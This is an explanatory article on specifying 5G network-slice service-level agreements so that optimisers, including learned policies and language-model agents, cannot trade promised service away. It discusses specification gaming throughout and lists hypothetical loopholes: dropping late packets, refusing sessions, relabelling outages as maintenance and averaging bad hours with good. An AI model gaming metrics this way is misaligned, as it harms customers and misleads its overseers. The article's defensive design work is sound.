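# How to specify service-level agreements so that network optimisers cannot trade them away

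## Network slices, service-level agreements and automatic optimisation

A network slice is a logical network that shares infrastructure with other slices but has its own performance promises. Mobile operators use slices to sell very different services over the same masts, cables and computers. Earlier generations of mobile technology took a one-size-fits-all approach. Cano Soveri, Gautam and colleagues explain in an overview for 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, that the fifth generation (5G) lets an operator tailor a logical network to each customer without building a physical one.

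Three services might share one network. The first is broadband. People watching video on their phones use a great deal of data but can tolerate a short delay, because the player stores a few seconds in advance. The second is remote control of machines, as when a driver in an office steers a crane in a port. The commands are tiny, but one that arrives late is useless and possibly dangerous. This service is latency-sensitive, meaning that its data lose their value after a short deadline. The third is electricity metering, a low-throughput service. A meter sends only a few bytes now and then, and they can take a minute, but the electricity company needs them to arrive. The trade publication Capacity sorts the uses of slicing in much the same way, into enhanced mobile broadband, ultra-reliable low-latency communication, and "massive machine-type" communication for large numbers of connected objects.

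### What the slices share

Radio capacity is usually the scarcest of the shared resources. A base station divides its spectrum into resource blocks, the smallest units it assigns. Each block is a narrow band of frequencies for a very short time. A block that carries video cannot also carry a crane command. A block also carries less data when the signal is weak, so a meter in a cellar needs several blocks to send what a phone near the mast can send in one.

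Behind the base station, transport links, mostly fibre or microwave, carry traffic from all the slices to the core network. The core network is software that registers devices and routes their data, and it runs on computers that the slices may also share. How much the slices share is a design choice for each part of the network. In an example from Cano Soveri and colleagues, one slice has its own radio equipment, while two others share the radio part but have separate core networks. An operator could likewise give the crane its own radio equipment and let broadband and meters compete for the same blocks, or put all three together and rely on software to divide the capacity.

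### Who sets the shares, and how fast

Several layers of software divide the capacity, working at very different speeds. The clearest published account comes from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that specifies how radio equipment and control software from different makers fit together. Its *O-RAN Architecture Description*, republished by the European standards institute ETSI in 2026, gives typical times for each layer. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), a research survey, adds what each layer controls and for roughly how many devices.

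| Software | Typical time for one round of control | Examples of what it sets | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-station scheduler | under 10 ms | which device gets which resource blocks, where the antenna beams point | about 10 |
| Near-real-time controller | 10 ms to 1 s | scheduling policy, the slices' shares of the radio | more than 100 |
| Management software, including the non-real-time controller | 1 s or more | network-wide policies, models and slicing | more than 1,000 |

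The slower layers steer the faster ones mainly by policy. For example, management software might issue a policy that the crane's slice should have a certain share of the blocks in a certain cell. The near-real-time controller reads the base station's measurements for each cell or device and adjusts the shares several times a second as the load changes. The scheduler then allocates blocks within the current shares. To keep the system stable, ETSI requires that, for any given use, the management layer's loop be significantly slower than the loop beneath it.

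These times limit where an operator can enforce a promise. If a crane command has to arrive within 20 milliseconds, the management software is too slow to help a command that is already waiting. It can only set things up beforehand so that the scheduler will probably send the next one in time. If the near-real-time controller fails, the specification requires the base station to keep providing service, though possibly without some of the optimisation, so a promise enforced only in that controller would presumably lapse.

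Language models are hard to place in this scheme. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 families of work on software that interprets requests and chooses network actions, often with a language model. Fifty of the families included a claim that the software fits a control loop or a time budget, but only four of them supported it with matching measurements. In the reviewers' own test, every decision met a 10-second budget when requests arrived alone, but none did when requests arrived at about five a second and had to queue. On this evidence, a language-model agent belongs, for now, with the management software, where it can change policies and limits but cannot handle individual packets.

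### The agreement and the loop that serves it

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the contract between operator and customer that states the promised performance and what happens after a breach. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) cites research by TM Forum, an industry association for telecoms operators and their suppliers, in which 70% of enterprises named SLA compliance as a priority and only around a third were satisfied with the services they receive.

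The contract goes through several translations before it reaches the equipment. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, publishes a template of attributes that can describe a slice, such as bandwidth or coverage. The operator fills in the template with the customer and turns it into a service profile, which holds the requirements for the whole slice. Separate requirements for the radio, core and transport parts are then derived from the service profile. For the crane, a person or program has to split one end-to-end delay into an allowance for each part. If the allowances are badly chosen, every part can keep to its own and the command can still arrive late. The software finally works with a set of targets, each of which is one measurable condition taken from the agreement.

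3GPP's standards provide for automatic loops that maintain such targets. As Cano Soveri and colleagues describe it, the loop monitors the service, analyses the measurements, decides on a change and executes it without human involvement. A person sets the goal and the boundaries within which the loop may make adjustments. If the loop cannot bring the service back within those boundaries, it has to notify a person or another management system, who may take over the decisions. The wording of a promise matters because the standards already divide the work this way, with people writing the goal and software acting on it.

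### Optimisers and the score

Besides keeping each slice within its targets, operators want to carry more traffic, use less electricity and earn more from the same equipment. For this they use optimisers, which are any software that chooses network settings to raise a score. An optimiser may be a learned policy, a language-model agent that reads reports and issues commands, or a solver, which computes the best settings from equations that describe the network. The score can be total data delivered, energy saved, revenue, or some mixture. For example, 3GPP's energy-efficiency indicator for a slice is the slice's performance divided by its energy consumption.

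Learned policies often come from reinforcement learning, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe as learning by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Three terms are enough to follow most of the systems in this field. The *state* is what the software can observe at a given moment, such as the length of each slice's queue and the quality of each device's signal. The *action* is what it may change, for example the share of resource blocks that each slice gets for the next tenth of a second. The *reward* is the number it receives afterwards. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

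r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Apart from any limits on the actions themselves, everything the operator wants has to enter through r. If something is missing from r, training gives the policy no reason to protect it.

Suppose the reward is the number of bits that a cell delivers. A resource block carries 1,000 bits for a phone near the mast and 200 bits for a meter in a cellar (the figures are invented, but a gap of this sort is ordinary). Moving ten blocks from meters to phones then raises the score by 8,000 bits, for as long as somebody is watching video. The crane's commands need hardly any capacity, but sending each one immediately requires keeping some blocks free, and an idle block adds nothing to the score. A policy that learned to starve both services would be doing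 what its reward trained it to do. It would be trading them away, which means accepting a breach of one service's target because the score gains more elsewhere. The natural repair is to subtract a penalty from the score for each breach, but the optimiser can still raise its score by breaching a target whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the penalty.

AI safety researchers call the general problem specification gaming, meaning behaviour that does well on an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, illustrate it with a household robot that, given the objective of minimising visible clutter, hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

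### How far operators had automated by late 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on how much control operators have handed to software. TM Forum grades network autonomy from Level 0, where people do the work by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), software at Level 4 observes, analyses, decides and executes, while people still help set the objective. TM Forum awards Level 4 for one job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network, so an operator with two such awards may do most of its other work at Level 2 or 3. TM Forum describes operators as reaching Level 4 "in specific network domains".

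By that narrow measure, progress is fast. TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, said in November 2026 that 20 operators held 53 Level 4 certifications, up from 15 at six operators; 87% of these came from Asia, TelecomTV reported. Progress across whole companies is slow. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, against 19% the year before. The same article cites a much more pessimistic study by the consultancy Accenture, which placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The two results are hard to reconcile, and TM Forum concedes that its assessment tool is too subjective.

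Tests on live networks may help with that. The press release *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026) describes a test in which assessors used production data to score China Unicom's handling of core-network faults at 3.8, and found that 98.3% of the system's diagnoses succeeded. That figure covers only faults, so it doesn't show whether an optimiser kept the promise made to one customer while improving service for another.

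Some of the certified jobs are optimisation in the sense used here. Viettel, a Vietnamese operator, holds Level 4 for coverage and for energy. According to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026), its coverage software can adjust the network in about two minutes at major events, adding more than 3% to capacity, and its energy software cuts base stations' power use in quiet hours and restores capacity when quality deteriorates. Much then depends on whose quality the software measures. It would quickly detect a fall in average download speed but might miss a few hundred smart meters that failed to report at three in the morning. In Germany, O2 Telefónica credits AI-based energy optimisation with reducing electricity costs in its antenna network by around 10%, according to RCR Wireless. Its parent company, Telefónica, had twelve Level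 4 use cases at the end of 2025 and aims for Level 4 overall in 2030.

Language-model agents mostly have less freedom. O2 Telefónica's assistant suggests diagnostic steps to engineers, who decide what to do. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, says operators generally deploy agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, while acting without people remains a longer-term ambition. Some operators already go further. NBN Co in Australia has a validated system in which an AI agent predicts and repairs the damage that certain weather does to radio signals, and reverses its own changes if necessary, with no person in the standard workflow. The Malaysian operator DNB has Level 4 validation for three of five categories of radio fault, which it says make up 98% of daily incidents, though Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*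 (2026) notes that human supervision stays in place. Research on 50 operators, cited by Telecoms Tech News, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

People who review exceptions see only the decisions that the system flags. An optimiser that sacrifices a meter reading to carry more video may raise no alarm and only score slightly better, and at the speeds in the table above no person could check each decision. The operator therefore has to write the protection down beforehand, in a form that ensures no gain elsewhere can outweigh a breach.

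## Why a penalty for breach lets an optimiser trade a service away

A penalty is the easiest protection to add to an optimiser, because the designer can leave the rest of the software alone. The learned slicing systems that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2024) discuss in *PSASlicing* rely on penalties, and they warn that the design itself leaves room for occasional breaches. The argument for that worry is short:

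1. A finite penalty sets an exchange rate between breaches and whatever else the score counts.
2. At that rate, the gain from a breach is sometimes larger than the penalty.
3. A competent optimiser takes the action with the higher score.
4. So a competent optimiser sometimes breaches.

A penalty for breach sets an exchange rate between breaches and throughput, almost by definition. If the score is throughput in Mbps minus 200 for each breach, then one breach offsets a gain of 200 Mbps for one period. Operators buy an optimiser because it takes the higher score, and a better optimiser will find more of the breaches that raise the score. The main point open to dispute is whether the gain ever exceeds the penalty, which depends on the numbers.

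### Lending out a crane's reserve

Suppose the network reserves 20 Mbps in the port crane's slice for bursts, when the crane's cameras and controls all send at once. Average use is only 2 Mbps, so the optimiser can lend the other 18 Mbps to broadband, and each Mbps it lends adds one point to its score. If a burst comes while broadband is using the reserve, the network cannot take the capacity back in time, and the crane's commands arrive late.

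Let p be the fraction of periods with a burst and w the penalty for each breach. Lending gains 18 points a period and costs p × w on average, so it pays whenever

18 > p × w.

With a weight of 200 and bursts in 10% of periods, lending incurs an average penalty of 20 points, and the optimiser does not lend the reserve. In a quiet month at the port, bursts come in only 5% of periods. The average penalty falls to 10 points, so the optimiser lends the reserve and every burst fails. The contract, the weight and the software are the same, and a late command does as much damage as before.

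The break-even weight is 18/p, which is 180 when bursts come in 10% of periods, 360 at 5% and 18,000 at 0.1%. Because rarer harms need a larger weight, a given weight gives the least protection to services that customers buy for emergencies.

A learned policy also has to estimate p from experience. If bursts come independently in one period out of 1,000, a training run of 1,000 periods has a 37% chance of containing none. In such a run, lending never incurs a penalty, and a larger penalty weight would not change that because there are no breaches for it to multiply.

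The same calculation gives the failure rate that a weight allows. Dividing 18 by 200 gives 9%, so an operator who chooses a weight of 200 has agreed, perhaps without noticing, to let the crane fail in up to 9% of periods. If the port would tolerate failure in only one period in 10,000, the weight has to be at least 180,000. Even then, if bursts occur in fewer than one period in 10,000, the optimiser lends all the time and every burst fails. This would breach a contract that counts failed bursts but not one that counts failed periods.

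Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored staying parked above driving. Under the strictest of the nine, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

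One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and none of them controlled a car on the road. But the mistake has little to do with cars. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looked right, and a weight that produces behaviour that looks right in testing may still imply a level of risk that nobody would accept in a contract.

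### Would a large enough weight do?

Making the penalty weight very large can prevent this trade, and mathematicians have long known the conditions under which it works. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin and Zangwill in the 1960s.

Let f(x) be the cost that the optimiser minimises (its score with the sign reversed), and let h(x) be positive when the settings x miss the target and zero or less when they meet it. The exact penalty method, as *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) presents it, minimises

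f(x) + ρ × max{0, h(x)}

with the weight ρ set above the largest Lagrange multiplier. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable score improves as the operator relaxes a target. If each unit of breach costs more than it could gain, breaching never pays, and the penalised problem has the same solution as a problem that forbids the breach outright. For the crane, the multiplier is 18/p, the break-even weight again. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for learned policies: with a weight at least as large as the largest multiplier, the penalised and the constrained versions of each policy update have the same optimal solutions.

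The argument above covers only the case where the gain from a breach exceeds the penalty, which need not happen. But this result has conditions, one of which concerns the shape of the penalty. Suppose that a breach of size v gains 18v and the designer sets the penalty to ρv², as designers often do because smooth functions are convenient. The best choice is then v = 9/ρ, which is above zero for every finite weight ρ, because the penalty for a very small breach is much smaller than the gain. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the general rule that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem exactly, and only certain penalties with a kink at the limit can do it with a finite one.

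Burke's condition, called calmness, roughly requires that relaxing the target by a small amount u improve the best score by no more than some fixed multiple of u. If the improvement grew like √u instead, then for any penalty weight ρ, a breach smaller than 1/ρ² would improve the score by more than the penalty. Burke proved that a finite exact penalty exists if and only if the problem is calm, and he considers this a weak requirement that many problems meet. However, the theorem rules out better-scoring breaches only among settings close to the solution, and this covers all settings only when the problem is convex.

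Many systems charge for every breach, whereas the exact method charges only for breaches beyond what the contract allows. Suppose the port's contract tolerates late commands in 1% of periods and bursts come in 10% of them. The operator could lend the reserve in one period out of ten and stay within the contract. No fixed charge per breach produces that behaviour. With a charge below 180 the optimiser always lends, above 180 it never does, and at exactly 180 every amount of lending scores the same.

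Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point by minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is where sin x equals ε. If the designer instead adds c × sin x to the objective, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which ignores the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x much further below the limit than necessary. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave exactly 70%. Of the weights that met the minimum, the one that came closest to it reached 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, and they exempt classical penalties on the excess over a limit from their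 criticism.

### Finding the weight and living with it

Even with the right kind of penalty, an operator still has to choose ρ. The theorem requires it to exceed the largest multiplier, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unknown beforehand. In a network, the multiplier also changes. The crane's multiplier doubles when bursts become half as common, and doubles again if broadband traffic becomes twice as valuable, say during a football final. In some states it may have no useful upper bound. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) considers critically dangerous states in which the multiplier tends to infinity and a finite penalty gives only a sub-optimal solution. Knox and colleagues add that the effective weight on collisions generally has to rise as a driving policy improves, because a weight that prevents risky driving in a good policy can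 cause a bad one to stay parked.

The best evidence that a penalty can work comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They either raised the penalty's weight in steps up to a cap or rescaled the learning signals so that one fixed weight suited different tasks. Both methods worked, and learning stayed stable over a wide range of weights. But these were simulated movement tasks in which the unwanted events were common enough to learn from (one task allowed an average cost of 50 per episode). A crane slice that has one serious burst a month gives the software far fewer events to learn from.

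When harm is rare, the software has trouble learning from a large penalty weight. In the crane example, the average penalty for lending at the break-even weight is always 18 points per period, but it comes as a long run of zeros followed by one huge loss. The table shows how much the penalty varies from period to period, and how many periods the software has to average before the typical error in its estimate falls to 18 points, which is still as large as the gain from lending.

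| Periods with a burst | Break-even weight | Standard deviation of the penalty | Periods to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 54 | 9 |
| 5% | 360 | 78 | 19 |
| 1% | 1,800 | 179 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 569 | 999 |

A useful estimate needs perhaps a hundred times as many periods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2022) calls 15 minutes a practical interval between changes to the optimiser's settings in a large network. At that rate, even the 999 periods in the last row take more than ten days.

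This fits what researchers report from practice. *CSPO* lists noisier learning and overly cautious behaviour among the effects of large weights. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the error from learning with sampled data grows in proportion to the weight. Liu and colleagues, writing about slicing, say that too small a weight punishes breaches too little and too large a weight stops the software from exploring. They add that good weights are especially hard to find when there are several constraints.

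If the operator applies a weight of 18,000 to every slice to protect the rarest bursts, the optimiser will also hold capacity idle for customers who burst in 1% of periods and would hardly mind a delay. The operator may then be tempted to lower the weight a little. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this relaxes the requirement just as surely as raising a stated limit would, but can pass for routine tuning. An engineer would have to explain a change from "at most 1% late" to "at most 3% late", but might not have to explain changing the weight from 18,000 to 6,000 in a settings file.

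A very large penalty weight is therefore reasonable when the harm is frequent enough to measure and the possible gain has a known ceiling. The crane example does not comfortably meet either condition. An operator who knows enough about the traffic to calculate a safe weight also knows the limit that the weight is meant to enforce, and could give the optimiser that limit directly.

### Compensation as a price

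Many agreements promise the customer money after a breach. Software that maximises revenue treats this compensation as one more penalty, with a weight that lawyers and sales staff chose for other reasons. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the port pays €10,000 a month and gets €1,000 back for any month with a breach. If the operator can sell the crane's reserve to somebody else for €1,500, the optimiser will sell it, because its calculation leaves out the harm to the port, such as a ship left half-loaded at the quay. Further breaches in the same month add no compensation, so the effective weight falls to zero until the month ends. The operator also pays nothing for breaches that nobody detects. If monitoring catches only half of all breaches, the compensation has to double to have the same effect.

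Some engineers propose to trade on these terms deliberately. Salvat, Zanzi and colleagues (2018), in *Overbooking Network Slices through Yield-driven End-to-End Orchestration*, borrowed the idea from airlines, which sell more seats than the plane has because some passengers never turn up. Their system admits more slices than the network could serve if every customer used everything in the contract. For each customer it admits, it counts a cost of

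K × Pr[z < λ] − R

where R is the fee, K is the penalty the operator pays for a breach, z is the capacity the system reserves and λ is the customer's peak demand in the period. The system chooses which customers to admit and how much to reserve for each so as to make the total as low as possible. A larger reservation lowers the risk of paying K but leaves less room for another customer's R. Since the exact probability is hard to calculate, the system uses an estimate of risk that rises as the reservation shrinks, as the demand forecast becomes less certain and as the contract gets longer.

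Simulations of overbooking used the layouts of three operators' networks, in Romania, Switzerland and Italy, with penalties at three levels. At the lowest, failing to carry 10% of the agreed traffic cost the operator 10% of the fee, which is a refund. The other levels were four and sixteen times as high. On the Romanian network, with only broadband customers, reserving the full contracted amount for everyone earned 3 units of revenue, while overbooking earned up to 10 when customers used little of what they had bought. Higher penalties made the system overbook less and reduced the gains, except when demand was perfectly steady. In a small test with real base stations, overbooking let the operator accept seven of nine slice requests instead of four and raised revenue by 86% by the end of the day.

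Breaches were very rare in the main simulations. Even with the lowest of the three penalties and the most variable demand, their probability was under 0.0001%, and the network dropped at most 10% of the traffic when one occurred. When the researchers cut the penalty to a hundredth of a refund and made demand even more variable, the breach rate rose to 0.043% of samples, with losses of up to 20%.

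A separate rule probably did more than the penalty to prevent breaches. It forbids the system to reserve less than the forecast peak, whatever the revenue, so the optimiser could risk a breach only if demand might exceed the forecast. Without that rule in view, the combination of a nearly worthless penalty and hardly any breaches may seem to count against the argument.

The simulated demand was also easy to forecast. It followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was at most three quarters of the mean. For a crane that averages 2 Mbps, a burst to 20 Mbps would be at least 12 standard deviations above the mean, so the simulation would practically never produce one. The slices for large numbers of connected devices, such as meters, had a constant load.

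Delay is an even weaker point. When a customer's traffic exceeds the reservation but stays within the contract, the system stores the excess packets, acknowledges them to the sender at once and delivers them when capacity becomes free. That is sensible for a film, but a program controlling a crane would receive confirmation of a command that was still waiting in a queue. The model sets a delay limit for each slice, 5 milliseconds for the most urgent kind, but the limit covers only the fixed delay of the route and not the wait in the queue. The results are good evidence that operators can overbook steady, delay-tolerant traffic at little risk, but they provide almost no evidence about rare bursts with a deadline.

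### Customers who would rather have the money

Operators have a reason to overbook besides greed. Customers rarely use all the capacity they ask for, and reserving it anyway is expensive. *Overbooking 5G Networks* (Costa-Perez, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2019) cites measurements from a working mobile network in which giving each industry its own isolated resources reduced efficiency by almost a factor of ten. Customers will pay for most of that inefficiency. The paper accepts that an operator who overbooks too aggressively will drive customers away, and it relies on a well-chosen penalty to prevent this.

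For some customers that is a fair bargain. Take a firm that backs up its shops' sales records over a slice like the crane's, and suppose a late backup does it 50 points of harm. With bursts in 5% of periods, lending out the reserve gains 18 points a period and does 2.5 points of harm on average. The operator can compensate the firm in full and still have 15.5 points left. If part of that goes into a lower fee, both sides are better off than with a guaranteed reserve. Legal scholars call this efficient breach. A weight of 50 is then correct, and an optimiser that breaches is doing what both parties want. Ramirez and colleagues criticise penalties but recommend them where a quantity is a preference and not a requirement.

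The bargain depends on the compensation matching the loss, and on the customer having agreed to it. The port's loss is much harder to price, and a refund tied to the fee would not come close to covering it. A dropped link might delay a ship by an hour or injure a docker, and a crane driver who has learned that the link sometimes drops will work more slowly all day, even when the link is working.

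An operator can reasonably sell both a cheap promise, which it may break if it pays compensation, and an expensive one, in which the customer has bought the reserve itself. Both contracts will probably contain a compensation clause, and the optimiser's equation represents each clause as a K. The amount doesn't show which promise the operator may break for a payment. Somebody has to record that separately and, for the expensive promise, prevent the optimiser from trading away the reserve.

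## Turning a contract clause into a measurable target

An optimiser can enforce a contract clause only if someone has translated it into a metric that the network measures and a limit on that metric. If the measurement misses a breach, the penalty is zero regardless of its weight, and a hard constraint would miss the breach too.

Suppose the port's contract promises "99.999% of packets within 10 ms" for the remote-controlled crane. Software needs seven things to check a promise, and the clause gives only some of them.

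| Field | What the clause fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | the delay of a packet | one way, or there and back |
| Statistic | a share, 99.999% | a share of the packets sent, or of those that arrived |
| Threshold | 10 ms | whether there is any limit on how late the rest may be |
| Time window | nothing | an hour, a month or a year |
| Place of measurement | nothing | at the base station, or between the control program and the crane |
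| Traffic counted | "packets" | commands only, or camera pictures too; each crane, or all of them together |
| Exclusions | nothing | maintenance, oversized packets, traffic above the agreed rate |

The longest gap in control that the target allows depends on the time window. If the control program sends 100 commands a second, it sends 259.2 million in a 30-day month, and 0.001% of those is 2,592. The network could deliver all 2,592 late in a row, leaving the crane without a timely command for 26 seconds, and still meet the target. Over a year, the same percentage allows a gap of more than five minutes. Over a minute, it allows no late commands, because 0.001% of 6,000 commands is less than one.

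Which traffic is counted matters almost as much. Camera pictures at 2 Mbps add roughly 200 packets a second. If they are counted, the monthly allowance triples to 7,776 late packets, all of which could be commands.

### What the standards let an operator write down

The port and the operator would probably start by filling in GSMA's *Generic Network Slice Template* (NG.116, 2024). It includes a delay budget, which limits how long a packet may take between the device and the edge of the core network, and a packet error rate, which limits the share of packets that fail to arrive. It also includes availability, which is the time during which the service meets the agreed quality, divided by the time for which the system "is expected to deliver" it in a given area.

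The port's clause is about packets, so it belongs under the delay budget and the error rate. Somebody who enters 99.999% under availability has instead promised at most 26 seconds of bad service in a 30-day month, where "bad" means below the quality the parties agreed. The mistake is easy to make, since GSMA's ready-made template for ultra-reliable, low-latency services sets availability at 99.999% and leaves delay and errors to a standard quality class identified only by the number 82.

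The template also has gaps. GSMA marks isolation between slices for further study. The only indicator the template lists for performance monitoring is the success rate of service requests, so an operator can complete that entry without agreeing on how to report late packets.

The next document in the chain is the ServiceProfile, 3GPP's record of what a slice must deliver. In the version of TS 28.541 published by ETSI (2025), latency in each direction is a single whole number of milliseconds, with no percentage or time window. The field refers to another specification for the calculation, and 3GPP's *Integrity KPI*, from that specification, defines the radio part of the delay as an average. If the latency field contains "10" and nothing else records the promise, the software may aim for an average of 10 ms, which it could achieve with half the commands late.

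The percentage needs its own field, called reliability. 3GPP's *Information model definitions for network slice NRM*, an earlier text of the same model, makes latency, availability and reliability optional. A ServiceProfile could therefore be valid without containing any part of the port's clause.

The two documents are also inconsistent on data rates. ETSI describes a slice's rate as available throughout its coverage area and refers the reader to GSMA. But GSMA's guarantee covers only the resources the operator has set up, and it may fail if the devices are badly distributed. An electricity company that relied on ETSI's wording could get a lower rate than it expected if most of its meters were in cellars at the edge of a cell.

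### Promises that the customer cannot check

Some promises have no obvious number. *A Framework for Network Slices in Networks Built from IETF Technologies* (RFC 9543), by Farrel, Drake and colleagues, deals with these explicitly. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The framework covers only the connections between parts of a mobile network, but its vocabulary is useful for any slice.

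A *service level indicator* is a measurable quantity, such as latency in milliseconds. A *service level objective* is a value or range for that indicator, such as "latency ≤ 10 ms", which the customer can check by measuring its own traffic. A *service level expectation* is a request that the customer has little or no way of checking, such as keeping its data out of a certain country. The SLA contains both objectives and expectations.

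Isolation is an expectation in this sense. A burst of traffic in somebody else's slice should not affect the customer's service. If the port's delay rises from 4 ms to 7 ms, the port can't tell whether a neighbour's traffic or something else in the network caused it. And since 7 ms is within the limit, the port has no breach to report.

This is a serious problem for the crane's 20 Mbps reserve. An optimiser that has only the objectives will treat the reserve as free capacity, because in a month without bursts it can lend 18 Mbps of it to broadband customers and no delay measurement at the port will show a problem.

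The operator can see more than the customer can, because its software divides up the capacity. It can often rewrite an expectation as a condition on the settings, such as that no other slice may use those 18 Mbps at any time. Farrel and colleagues point out that an expectation effectively becomes an objective once the customer can verify it. A trustworthy log of the allocations that the port can read might be enough for that. Tools are starting to support the distinction between objectives and expectations. For example, ETSI's *OpenSlice 2026Q2 Release* (2026) adds a controller that manages templates for both.

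### Dropping the late packets

Even when a promise includes a number, an optimiser may be able to improve the number without improving the service. The loopholes below are possibilities that follow from the definitions, not documented cases, and the figures are invented. The loopholes require only that the software controls something that affects the measurement, not that it intends to cheat.

Suppose the control program sends a million commands in an afternoon and 1,000 of them would take longer than 10 ms. That is 99.9% on time, with a hundred times as many late commands as the contract allows. But if the base station deletes any command that has waited too long to arrive in time, and the monitoring software calculates the percentage over only the commands that arrived, the result is 100%. An optimiser that can adjust the deletion timer would probably find this by trial and error. Deleting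 old commands may even be good engineering, since a crane shouldn't act on a stale command and the deletion frees capacity for the next one, but it is a mistake to leave the deleted commands out of the percentage.

Dividing by the number of packets sent solves this. 3GPP's *Reliability KPI* defines reliability as the percentage of all transmitted packets that arrive within the time the service requires. Late and lost packets then lower the figure equally, so deleting a late packet doesn't improve it. A separate limit on losses would also work if it were just as strict, but a limit of 0.1% would allow all 1,000 deletions.

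GSMA counts late packets as lost too, but only for traffic it calls delay-critical, and only while the customer keeps to an agreed data rate and burst size. Some such condition is reasonable, because no network can deliver unlimited data on time, but the burst size can be set too low. If the radio network has 5 ms of the delay budget, the crane sends 1,250 bytes in that time at its average rate of 2 Mbps and 12,500 bytes during a burst at 20 Mbps. If the limit were based on the average, late packets would stop counting as lost during every burst, when the port most needs the protection.

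### Refusing sessions

A device has to open a session before it can send data, and a busy network may refuse. Suppose the port's machines try to open 1,000 sessions in a month, and the network refuses 50 and serves the other 950 without failures. The success rate is 100% if measured over accepted sessions, but 95% if measured over attempts. Refusals also reduce the load, which shortens the delay for the accepted sessions, so an optimiser with a target for delay and none for refusals can get closer to its target by refusing sessions.

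Under GSMA's definition of availability, an operator could argue that refused service requests don't count against it, because the system is not "expected to deliver" a service to a device that has no session. The success rate of service requests should show these refusals, but it is a separate indicator, and the contract may set no limit for it.

A better rule counts downtime from the first connection attempt until a session opens. If each of the 50 refused machines took two minutes to connect, the port's recorded downtime would be 100 machine-minutes. The operator can fairly ask for an exception when the customer connects more devices than it has paid for. GSMA's template already has attributes for the maximum number of devices and sessions, so the contract can exclude refusals above those limits and count all others.

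### Calling it maintenance

A customer may well agree to exclude maintenance from the availability figure. But if the contract excludes four hours a month, the service can be down for 0.56% of the time and still count as 99.999% available. Those four hours are more than 500 times the 26 seconds of monthly downtime that 99.999% seems to allow.

Who decides what counts as maintenance also matters. If the energy-saving software can mark a cell as under maintenance, it could switch the cell off at three in the morning, when few people are watching video but a ship may be unloading, and the outage would be left out of the calculation.

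To prevent this, a person should enter each maintenance period in a calendar that the optimiser can read but not change. The contract can cap total maintenance time, require a week's notice and count any overrun as downtime. The operator should also report availability with maintenance included, so that the port can see how much the exclusion raises the figure.

*Precision Availability Metrics (PAMs) for Services Governed by Service Level Objectives (SLOs)*, by Mirsky, Halpern and colleagues, gives similar advice about thresholds and measurements in general. It recommends that operators secure both against tampering and keep track of which settings were in force when the network took each measurement. The advice is meant for human attackers, but the same precautions work against an optimiser with too many permissions.

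### Averaging good hours with bad

A long time window lets good hours make up for bad ones. A promise of 99% availability over a 30-day month allows 7.2 hours of downtime, which an optimiser could schedule as 14 minutes every evening, when broadband earns the most. Pooling devices has the same effect. If ten cranes share one monthly figure, a single crane can receive all 25,920 late commands (more than four minutes' worth) while the other nine receive none.

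A shorter window and a separate count for each crane remove most of this freedom. Mirsky and colleagues suggest also dividing time into short intervals and classifying each one. An interval is *violated* if at least one measure is worse than a first threshold, and *severely violated* if at least one is worse than a second, critical threshold. They also count a service as unavailable whenever it misses its objectives, even if the connection still works.

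For the crane, the interval could be one second. A second would count as violated if any command was late, and as severely violated if more than ten of its 100 commands were late. The month's 2,592 late commands would produce up to 2,592 violated seconds, none of them severe, if they were spread thinly, but only about 26, all of them severe, if they came together. The contract needs limits on both kinds of violation, because with a limit on violated seconds alone, an optimiser would do better by causing one long outage, which is much worse for the port than a late command every quarter of an hour or so.

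A limit on the longest single outage is simpler still. Farrel and colleagues note that availability often comes with such a limit and a measurement period. Mirsky and colleagues leave the longest disruption out of their list of measures because, they say, anyone who needs it can easily calculate it.

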